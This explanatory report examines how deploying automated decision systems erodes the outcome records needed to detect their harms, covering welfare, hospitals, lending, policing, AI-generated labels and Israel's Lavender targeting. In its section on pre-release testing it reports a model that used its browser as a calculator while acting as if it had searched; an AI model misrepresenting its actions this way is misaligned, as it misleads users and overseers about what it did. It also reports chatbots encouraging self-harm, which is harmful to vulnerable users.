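# How AI Deployment Changes the Outcome Data Needed to Detect Its Harms

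## What has to be recorded before a harm can be detected

In fiscal year 2025, software handled almost 2.9 million calls a month on the national telephone line of the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits. A year earlier, it handled about 300,000 a month. The agency offers a survey about the call to callers who have spoken to an employee, but not to those served only by software, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

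An automated system is software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions about people, whether or not it learns from data. Armies use such systems to pick targets, police forces to identify people by their faces, and welfare agencies to decide whose payments to stop. Chatbots built on general-purpose AI advise the public on illness and money. The deploying institution is the organisation that uses the system on people, and the developer is whoever built it.

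Detecting whether a system harms people requires knowing what happened to them after the decision. The institution that deploys the system usually keeps most of the relevant records, and deployment can change what gets recorded. The clerk who used to hear complaints may no longer handle the cases, or there may be too many decisions for staff to check. Automation can also improve records, since software can log every decision where a clerk noted only a few. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and studying evidence of how a system behaves and what effects it has once it is in use. The field is young. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops for the US standards institute NIST, reports few validated methods and no settled vocabulary.

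### Outcomes, uses, links and denominators

Suppose a welfare agency's software compares benefit claims with tax data and wrongly stops a man's housing benefit. He appeals. Eight months later a tribunal orders the agency to pay him back, and by then he has lost his flat. Anyone who wants to know whether the software is harming people needs four pieces of information:

- *Outcome data* are records of what happened to people after a decision: the stopped payment, the tribunal's ruling, the eviction.
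- A *use record* shows that the system played a part in a particular decision, and what it put out. In this case it is the log entry for the day the software flagged the claim.
- The *link* is whatever ties the outcome to the use record, such as a claim number that appears in both the tribunal's file and the software's log.
- The *denominator* is the number of decisions or people among whom one counts the harms, for instance all the payments the software stopped that year.

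With the outcome data alone, the agency can repay the man but can't tell whether a clerk or the software stopped his money. The use record alone shows that the software flagged a claim, but not whether the flag was correct. If the tribunal files by appeal number and the software by claim number, the agency may know that tribunals restored 400 payments without knowing how many of those the software had stopped. Even if a link between the records showed that it was 300, the log would also have to include the stopped payments that nobody disputed, because 300 is 30% of 1,000 stopped payments but only 0.03% of a million.

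The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of reports about medical devices. On its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page, the agency warns that nobody can work out from these reports how common an event is, because people may under-report events and the agency lacks information on how often the devices are used.

A single welfare office may hold all four pieces, but with general-purpose AI they are more dispersed. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes information on how firms build models into products, how people use those products, and the resulting incidents and effects. Different companies in the supply chain hold different parts of this information, and the paper's case for government involvement rests largely on the need to combine them. Some outcomes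 can't be recorded even with honest record-keeping, because a person whom the system refused never gets the chance to prove the refusal wrong (the problem of selective labels).

### From a harm to a published figure

A harm is counted in public statistics only after people have completed six steps, and different people control different steps.

| Step | Who controls it | How a break looks from outside |
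|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | The person harmed, relatives, front-line staff | No complaints, exactly as if there were no harm |
| Someone reports it | The same people, though the institution decides how hard reporting is | Few complaints, which can pass for satisfaction |
| Staff record the report | The deploying institution, through its forms and its definition of harm | Lawyers and journalists know of cases that the official count lacks |
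| Someone links it to the system | Whoever holds the use records: the institution, sometimes the developer | The harm appears in the statistics as ordinary error |
| Someone adds up the cases | The institution's analysts, a regulator, researchers with access | Scattered stories, each of which the institution can call isolated |
| Someone publishes the total | The institution's leadership, a regulator or a court | A series that stops, or a reply that no figures are available |

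Breaks low in the table are easier to repair, because an auditor can demand a total that an agency has not published, but not a note that nobody wrote. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports reveal harms but have to be added together before anyone can act on them. Totals can also reveal harms that no single victim could notice. If software rejects one group of applicants slightly more often than another, each rejection looks reasonable and the pattern appears only in the total.

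American hospitals fail to record many harms even when no automated system is involved. Reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department identified harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems contained those events. Hospitals had missed half, according to the inspector general's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The health-industry newsletter Daily Briefing (2025) reports that of 266 events, hospitals had failed to record 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. In 46% of the missed events, staff had not taken the first step of recognizing what happened as harm.

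Hospitals also failed to report some of the harm they had recorded. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* tracks the 94 events that hospitals recorded. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, but they reported five. They reported another seven voluntarily. In total, 12 of the 266 events, or under 5%, reached an outside body by these routes.

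### A falling count and a rising harm

The recording rate is the share of actual harms that end up in a record someone can search. It follows that

recorded harms = actual harms × recording rate

and the actual harms are in turn the number of decisions multiplied by the share of them that do harm. Take an agency that automates a task and then makes ten times as many decisions. The figures are invented:

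| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that do harm | 2% | 2% |
| Actual harms | 200 | 2,000 |
| Recording rate | 50% | 4% |
| Recorded harms | 100 | 80 |
| Recorded harms per 1,000 decisions | 10 | 0.8 |

Suppose the number of decisions grows tenfold, the share that do harm stays the same, and the share of harmful decisions that get recorded falls from 50% to 4%. The count of recorded harms then falls by a fifth, even though ten times as many decisions do harm. Dividing the count by the number of decisions, to correct for growth, makes the result more misleading, because recorded harms per decision fall by 92%. Under these conditions, the count falls whenever the recording rate drops below a tenth of its old value, which is 5% here.

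But the 80 records are equally consistent with a fall in harm. If the agency had kept recording half of all harms but cut the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 0.16%, it would have caused 160 harms and still have 80 records. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires a second source, such as an outside check on a random sample of decisions, or one of the statistical methods for estimating unrecorded harm.

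Public databases of AI incidents have the same defect. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note that a raw count mixes people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use, and that readers then take missing data for an absence of harm. Press attention can also raise a count when nothing has got worse. They recommend comparing trends, because a constant bias cancels out between one period and the next. This works as long as the recording rate stays constant, which is why they require a fixed measurement protocol. It is risky to assume a fixed protocol in an institution that has just automated the work that produced its records. Even without automation, the recording rate can differ widely. An earlier review, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture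 Most Patient Harm*, put the share of harm captured at 14%.

Mengesha and colleagues also give an example that shows what a denominator adds to a count of harms. They estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share in which chatbots responded this way therefore fell from roughly 60% to a third, even though the number grew. These estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's own figures, which the researchers extended to other companies' products. The AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, contained two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

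### Why testing before release is not a substitute

Gaps in the records would matter less if developers could predict harms before release, and to some extent they can. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and after release the team ran the same grader on real traffic. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall. One misbehaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, occurred 21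 times as often as forecast (35.2 per 100,000, against a forecast of 1.7).

Rare failures are harder to detect before release. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but the expected number in 100 million real conversations is ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the failure, then extrapolating to the far larger number of queries after release. This method helps with behaviour the testers have already thought to look for.

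Both methods predict what a model will write, not what people will do with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults invented medical situations and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever help they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important, and users often failed to take up good suggestions. Newer systems have since replaced all three models and may be better at asking questions. The more durable finding is that neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients had predicted the problem.

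Records also have to cover the institution around the system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baltimore-area high school where a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. The software's ordinary mistake led to an armed response because the procedure had no step for a person to confirm the alarm. In 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, the researchers found harm most often alongside misuse and failures of deployment context and governance, and less often alongside defects in the model. This ranking is provisional because the coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure and the data exclude incidents that weren't publicly reported.

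The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that judging a system's risk in practice requires examining real deployments and their consequences. But outcome data arrive after someone has been hurt, and Rao and colleagues cite research in which the correct answers needed to judge a live system were often late, costly or missing. A good test before release can prevent harm, though its result is still a forecast. The OpenAI team could quantify the 21-fold error in its forecast only by measuring again after release.

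### The before-and-after check

Whether automation has cost an institution its outcome data is a question of fact, and one can put it in the same form to an army, a police force or a benefits office:

1. List each record that existed before deployment and each that exists after it: outcome data, use records, links and denominators.
2. For every record that ended, shrank or changed its definition, establish who did this and when.
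3. Work out what the automated system had to do with the change. It may have replaced the person who made the record, or produced more decisions than staff could follow up, or merely arrived in the same year.
4. Set down the institution's own explanation.

Listing what was recorded before deployment helps avoid mistaking a record that never existed for one that was lost. For example, Social Security does not store the waiting time it quotes to callers who accept a callback, so nobody can check whether it called them back within that time. This is a gap in the records, but the audit contains no sign that the agency ever kept the figure.

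The survey on the same telephone line is a different case. It covered only calls handled by employees, and 87% of respondents said that one contact had resolved their issue. But employees handled 33 million calls in fiscal 2025, while software handled 35 million, so the survey covered a channel that took less than half of the calls served. Automation contributed directly to this gap by moving callers to a channel without the survey. How fast the gap grew is less certain, because the auditors did not verify the earlier year's figure and the agency counted automated responses instead of calls until April 2025. The audit also does not show that the agency ever surveyed callers served only by software, so the growing gap reflects the shift to software rather than the cancellation of a survey.

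The agency's public statistics changed in the same year, apparently for another reason. In March 2025 the agency added 13 telephone measures to its website, in April it kept three of them and added others, and in July it removed all but a handful. Its specialists told the auditors that these choices reflected what the agency's changing leadership, with five heads in twelve months, thought was most important for the public. Nothing in the audit connects the removals with the software.

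For callers who don't get a survey, the Social Security Administration says it collects feedback on automated service through its website and routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls. The website form covers every channel, and callers have to go there to fill it in. In its press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the agency presented the audit as confirmation that its telephone metrics were accurate and its service had improved. The auditors did find both, but they based this on call counts and waiting times, which don't show how many of the 35 million automated calls ended with the right answer.

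## Outcomes that cannot be observed even with honest record-keeping

The Social Security Administration could phone a sample of callers to learn how many of its automated calls ended with the right answer. But a bank can't learn whether the loan applicants its software rejected would have repaid, because they never got the loans.

Deploying an AI system can make outcome data unavailable even when everyone keeps careful and honest records. A decision may rule out the outcome that would have tested it, and a warning may prevent the harm it predicted. The system may also determine where people look for harm, or supply the answers that people later check it against. All of these problems have partial remedies, most of which involve treating some people differently than the system would have.

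### Refusals that nobody can prove wrong

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The software refuses 300 and approves 700, of whom 35 default. The bank can calculate from its records that 5% of its approvals were wrong. Refusing someone who would have repaid is also an error, but the records don't show how many of the 300 would have repaid. The software made 35 errors in total if all 300 would have defaulted and 335 if they all would have repaid, so its error rate across all applicants could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%.

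The gap between the two bounds is 30 percentage points, equal to the share of applicants the software refused. The gap would be just as wide with a million applicants. If the bank makes the software stricter, so that it refuses half of all applicants, the gap grows to 50 points. But the bank will probably record fewer defaults and may conclude that the software has improved.

In machine learning, a label is the recorded correct answer for a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes how decisions can determine which labels are recorded. In bail cases, for example, a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical researchers had long known of a similar problem. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, estimates of how well doctors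 diagnose it can be biased. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also found selective labels in child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended.

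An auditor can easily recognise selective labels by checking, for each decision the system can make, whether any outcomes were recorded. If none were recorded for people the system refused, any published accuracy figure covers only those it approved.

Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded attributes. Liu and colleagues show that this works only if applicants of every kind have some chance of approval. Automation tends to break that condition. Loan officers disagree, so a few applicants of almost every kind are approved, whereas software with a fixed cutoff refuses everyone below it. Without assuming anything about the missing outcomes, Liu and colleagues can sometimes prove that a better system exists, as judged by certain measures of accuracy and fairness.

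Differences between human deciders can supply some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences to test software, in a method they call contraction. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge releases 700. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 whom the software rates as riskiest. The lenient judge released all of the remaining 700, so the court knows which of them failed to return, and the analyst can compare that number with the number among the strict judge's 700. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same kind of variation to train a model instead of testing one.

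Contraction gives no information about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. It also requires decision-makers who disagree, and full automation removes them. Analysing past disagreements harms nobody, but prolonging disagreement to collect data would leave a defendant's liberty dependent on which judge hears the case. It seems better to save the records of which judge made each decision before the software takes over.

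An institution that still employs people to make decisions can also run a trial. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing people who decide alone with people who have AI advice. Randomisation gives two large groups about the same share of applicants who would repay. Suppose officers working alone make 680 loans that are repaid per 1,000 applicants, and officers with advice make 665. Then the advised officers turned away about 15 more people per 1,000 who would have repaid, even though nobody knows how many applicants in either group would have repaid in total. This holds only if an applicant's repayment depends on getting the loan and not on how the officer reached the decision.

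**Random exceptions** are the most direct remedy. If the bank lends to 30 of the 300 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 12 repay, then about 120 of the 300 refusals were probably wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 170. This narrows the range for the software's total errors from 35–335 to about 105–205, but the bank bears the losses on the 18 loans that aren't repaid.

Making some decisions at random can have only a small effect on overall performance. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that randomizing 8% of decisions lowered the system's score by about half a percent, though it did not evaluate the full effect on cash. An institution can also make exceptions where they are most informative, and *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a way to rank groups of cases by how much uncertainty each revealed outcome removes relative to its cost. Old records are a poor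 guide to whether such a policy will be worthwhile. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines a résumé screener that deliberately explores, but it had to work around the missing outcomes of candidates the firm never interviewed.

The ethical objection is that an exception exposes someone to a risk the institution thinks it could have avoided. A borrower who defaults ends up in debt, and a defendant released by lottery may hurt somebody. The objection would be much weaker where the exception gives a person something at the institution's expense.

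An agency can test the software's refusals by paying some benefits that the software would have stopped, which costs the agency money. Testing an approval would mean stopping a benefit at random, and that would take income from someone entitled to it. Most of the unseen errors are among the refusals, where exceptions are easier to defend.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

Suppose hospital software flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra care. Staff respond to the warnings and prevent 40 of these deteriorations. The software was right about 60 patients, but the record shows only 20 deteriorations among the flagged patients.

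| | Without extra care | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Precision (share of warnings that come true) | 60% | 20% |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients whom the software flagged) | 60 of 90, or 67% | 20 of 50, or 40% |

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. The more often staff acted on a warning and the better the treatment worked, the worse an unchanged model appeared. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured precision differed from its true value by about 65%, and measured sensitivity by about 40%. A hospital that relied on such figures might stop using a model that was saving lives.

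A model's accuracy can also rise because its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy. Without treatment, these patients die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model becomes better at distinguishing patients who die early from those who live longer. Whether a rise or fall in accuracy indicates harm depends on which patients doctors treated before deployment and which they treat now.

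A hospital can check for masking by looking at the patients the system did not flag. Ansari and colleagues show that masking does not distort the rate of harm among these patients if the system affects care only by flagging patients. Falling precision therefore suggests masking if treatment has become more common and harm among unflagged patients has stayed level. If harm among unflagged patients has risen, the model may really be getting worse, or the patients may be sicker.

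One way to monitor such a system is to follow only the patients whom staff did not treat, since treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. These patients mostly have low scores, so a simple accuracy figure for them is misleading. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that analysts can still detect a decline in the system's performance by comparing patients with similar scores over time, if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same score, doctors' treatment choices depend on nothing else that affects the outcome. The second allows that doctors may use information that isn't in the data, but requires the resulting bias to stay constant so that it cancels out. Applied to real records, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic about a calculator that predicts nausea after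 surgery.

This method may work worst in hospitals where doctors follow the software most closely. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When risk then changed most among high-risk patients, detecting the change took much longer because few of those patients remained untreated.

Ansari and colleagues instead try to calculate what would have happened without the system. They estimate how much it changed the rate of harm across all patients, divide that by the share of patients it flagged, and subtract the result from the recorded precision:

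true precision = recorded precision − (change in harm rate ÷ share flagged)

In the example above, warnings reduced deterioration by 40 in 1,000 patients, a change of −4 percentage points, and the software flagged 10% of patients. The formula gives 20% + 40% = 60%, the correct figure. The 4-point change is hard to estimate. Analysts have to work it out from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now receive it. They have to account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that they have. They also need a record of who received treatment, which hospitals don't always keep.

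The alternative is to hold out a randomly chosen group of patients. The software produces no score for them, and they receive the care doctors would give without it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares this to a clinical trial, because the difference between the groups shows the effect of the scores and the treatment they prompt. Developers can also use the held-out group to retrain the model. If they instead retrain on patients whom the old model helped to save, the new model will learn that dangerous symptoms are fairly safe.

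In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) calculated how large a group of patients should go without a score so that the score can be updated accurately. They used a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If this group is too small, the updated score is inaccurate for everyone, but a larger group leaves more women without a score. On synthetic data resembling the original patients' data, one method put the best size at 10,271 women and another at 13,313. Under common assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a country with four times as many patients needs a group only twice as large.

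The objection to a held-out group is that its members lose whatever benefit the system brings. Ansari and colleagues consider this more serious once doctors have come to rely on a tool and it has become part of standard care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that omitting such a group is often unethical, because the alternatives expose the whole population to harm from inaccurate scores. Their argument is convincing for a score that needs regular updating and whose absence does limited damage, but much less convincing for a sepsis alarm, where one missing warning can kill. The objection is weakest at the start of deployment, when nobody yet knows whether the system helps. If a hospital introduces the system ward by ward in random order, the wards still waiting serve as the held-out group.

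### Harm recorded only where the system sends people

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to direct patrols. Officers find crime where they patrol, and their reports go back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with probability equal to its share of the incidents recorded so far. If the officer finds a crime there, that area's share grows.

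If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area. If the rates are equal, the split depends on chance and on the records the system started with, and the software's estimates never converge on equal rates. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. To match those estimates, the area with the most past incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols and the area with the second most should have received the rest. The model sent all of them to the first area. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found a similar drift in a simulation of Baltimore, where patrols covered the city less evenly after about a year than on the first day. These simulations show that the loop can occur, but a real police force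 has other sources of information that may dampen it.

Reports from residents are one such source. If they count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives the area with the 10% rate 46.4% of patrols, when it should have 47.6%. That error is far smaller than when the area gets no patrols at all. The calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, and the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that residents don't. Still, it suggests that a complaint channel can be valuable if it doesn't depend on where the system sends staff.

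An auditor can detect the feedback loop by dividing the number of incidents found by the number of visits. If officers record nine times as many incidents in one area as in another but also go there nine times as often, the two areas have the same rate of incidents per visit. The calculation requires a log of every visit, including those that found nothing. The same applies to fraud inspectors who follow a risk score and to officers who respond to automated gunshot alerts.

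Ensign and colleagues' remedy uses the same logic. If the software sends officers to one area on 90% of days and another on 10%, the police discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second, then update the software with the rest. In the simulations, patrols then settled around the correct split. The police can do this without knowing how the software works, but they lose data and the predictions remain noisy. The remedy also doesn't help with an area that officers never visit, since there are no incidents to reweight. Such areas need occasional random patrols, and their residents may object to being stopped because of a lottery, though residents of the areas that the software keeps choosing have a similar complaint.

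A system can also change the harm itself, as well as where people record it. Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) takes the term from Perdomo and colleagues (2020), who examined what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on outcomes it has influenced. Under certain conditions, the predictions settle and essentially predict their own effect.

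Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give an example of why this stability can be undesirable. A patient has a 50% risk of illness without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the risk score. After repeated retraining, the score might settle at 30%, prompting a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. An accuracy check would find nothing wrong because predicted and actual risk agree, even though full treatment would have lowered the risk to 10%.

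For this reason *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that people monitoring a system must define their target as a causal effect of the system before deciding what data to collect. The problem is harder when a system both changes behaviour and hides outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this combination, which can arise when a lender's model influences applicants' behaviour but the lender sees repayment only from those it accepts.

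### When the system's output becomes the correct answer

Suppose a benefits office's software flags 1,000 claims as invalid, and 600 of them really are. A clerk who can see the flags reviews each claim and overturns 100 of the 400 wrong ones. The office's files then list 900 invalid claims. Someone who later tests the software against those files will find that 90% of its flags were correct. If the clerk had approved every flag without looking, the figure would have been 100%.

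Language models have made this problem more common, because developers can use them to produce labels in bulk where experts are scarce. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found in simulations that errors in such labels can substantially distort the measured performance of a diagnostic model, and that the distortion depends heavily on how common the condition is.

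Suppose a language model labels 95% of sick patients and 95% of healthy patients correctly. Among 2,000 patients of whom 100 are sick, it labels 190 as sick, but 95 of those are healthy. A perfect diagnostic model would identify only the 95 who are sick, so it would appear to miss half the cases. If 1,000 of the 2,000 were sick, the same perfect model would appear to find 95% of cases. The labelling errors in this example make the diagnostic model look worse than it is because they are unrelated to its own errors. If both models make the same mistakes, the diagnostic model looks better than it is, as the benefits software did.

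AI-assisted labels and AI-generated text can also affect the models trained on them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that the quality of AI-assisted labels changed both an evaluation's conclusions and the behaviour of models trained on the labels, though physicians labelled only 50 cases. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested what happens when a model learns to write hospital discharge summaries from its own earlier output. Physicians kept about 59% of the text written by the first-generation model, which was trained on real summaries, and much less of the text from later generations.

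To tell whether labels are contaminated, an auditor needs to know who or what produced each one, and whether any human labeller had already seen the system's output. Few records include this. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends recording the source of every label and including AI-labelled cases in random audits. It also proposes training two otherwise identical models, one on AI labels and one on labels from clinicians or independent adjudicators, before claiming that AI labels are an adequate replacement. A hospital that buys a finished model can't do this, but it can ask the vendor where the labels came from.

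Blind second review applies the same principle to individual decisions. A second person judges a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the first decision, and a third settles any disagreement. If reviewers checked 100 of the benefits office's 1,000 flags, they would find about 60 correct, give or take ten, which is enough to reject the official figure of 90%. The sample should also include claims the software did not flag, or the review will miss the invalid claims the software let through.

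The main expense of blind review is skilled labour, and experts also make mistakes and disagree. The ethical objection depends on when the review happens. If the blind reviewer makes the decision, hiding the system's output may deprive someone of a correct warning. If the review comes afterwards, nobody loses a warning, but more people read private files, and the office will learn that it wrongly stopped some people's payments and must be ready to repay them. Blind review is also of limited use for selective labels, because a second opinion on a refused loan doesn't reveal whether the applicant would have repaid it.

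## Military records of strikes and civilian deaths

A benefits office that doubts its files can have a second person review the claims. Military strikes are harder to review because bombing a house destroys much of the evidence, and the army usually holds the only record of why it chose that house.

Militaries keep two kinds of records that bear on civilian deaths. A bomb damage assessment, made after a strike, records what the weapon hit and, in some forces, whom it killed. Armies make these assessments mainly to learn whether the strike worked. A civilian harm assessment is an inquiry into a report that an operation hurt civilians. It usually depends on someone outside the military reporting a death and on the military having staff to read the report. Israeli intelligence officers say their army stopped making many bomb damage assessments in Gaza, and the United States has cut most of the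 staff who work on civilian harm assessments.

### Israel's checks before and after a strike

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets in the war that began in October 2023. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army disputes much of their account.

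By this account, the army in earlier wars bombed private homes only to kill senior commanders, and its list had a few dozen names. After these strikes, intelligence staff routinely carried out a bomb damage assessment, which established whether the commander had died and how many civilians had died with him. They did this partly by listening to bereaved relatives' phone calls.

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israeli intelligence had never tracked. To find them, the army used Lavender, software that gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resemble known militants. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. The officers describe how the checks changed:

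| Question | Earlier wars, senior commanders | First weeks of the 2023 war, junior suspects marked by Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person a militant? | Officers cross-checked evidence of his role | Software scored him, and an officer took about 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male |
| Who else is in the house? | Staff verified the number of people | Software estimated it |
| Is he at home now? | Officers established this in real time | Software sent an alert, and hours could pass before the strike |
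| Who died? | Bomb damage assessment | A report on whether the building had blown up |

The officers said the army dropped the last of these checks to save time. They did not know how many civilians a given strike had killed, or whether it had killed the suspect. The army kept the full procedure for strikes on senior commanders.

The purpose of the assessment probably explains this distinction. If a commander survived, the army would want to try again, so it had to find out whether the strike had succeeded. It learned about the civilians from the same phone calls. It had much less reason to check on a junior suspect when thousands more were on the list, and without that check it had no count of the civilians either.

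The officers described only one measurement of Lavender's accuracy, and it took place before the strikes. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not affiliated with Hamas.

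There are good reasons to doubt that it held. One officer said that the army lowered the score required for a strike when it ran short of targets, and a lower cutoff lets in people who resemble known militants less. Checking the sample also could not reveal mistakes that arose later. The same officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. The army's best chance of noticing such mistakes was to find out who had died.

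It is unclear how long the practice lasted. One officer said the army bombed junior suspects en masse only in the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs. But others said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, and needed a few more weeks before it was tracking everyone on them. The officers agreed that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. They did not say whether it had resumed the assessments.

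### The estimate that replaced a count of residents

Before a strike, the army still needed a figure for the civilians it expected to kill, because it had set a limit. For a junior suspect, the officers put this limit at 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks, though one said that it later fell to five and then rose again. In earlier wars, staff had spent a long time verifying how many people were in a house. Now software calculated the number:

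expected residents = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood's people thought to have stayed

The software calculated the number of residents before the war from the size of the building and its list of residents. If a house normally held ten people and the army believed that half the neighbourhood had left, the software estimated that five people were in the house. Its estimates sometimes included fractions of a person. In previous operations the army had watched houses to check the estimates, but this time it did not, to save time.

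An estimate like this can give the correct total for a neighbourhood while being wrong for every house in it. Suppose ten houses held ten people each and half of the 100 residents have fled. The software puts five people in each house, which gives the correct total of 50. But families under bombardment move in together. If the remaining 50 people are sheltering in two of the houses, with 25 in each, a strike on either one kills 25 people, even though the software's estimate of five is well under a limit of 15. One officer told Abraham of a case in which the army bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

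Losing both checks at once damages the records. A bomb damage assessment would have let the army compare five expected deaths with 25 actual ones and correct the software. Because no assessment was done, the file contains only the estimate, and anyone who reviews the strike later will conclude from it that the strike respected the limit. The benefits office in the earlier example made a similar mistake when it judged its software accurate by testing it against decisions the software had shaped.

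Officers sometimes learned what had happened. One described a suspect who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three officers knew of a strike on a family's home where the suspect turned out to be absent. These recollections show that there were errors and that a few were discovered. They can't show how often errors occurred, because the officers remember only the cases they happened to hear about.

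### The Israeli army's account

The army told Abraham that it has no list of people to kill and that its software only assists officers. It said that an analyst must independently verify every target and that the army assesses the expected harm to civilians for each strike individually. It also said that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians, which the officers partly confirmed. The replies quoted in the article concern the choice of targets, and none deals with what the army checked after a strike.

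In December 2024 a separate New York Times investigation found that the army had routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. The Times did not limit this finding to junior suspects or to targets chosen by software, so the gap in reviews may have been wider than the one Abraham's sources described. The army acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods.

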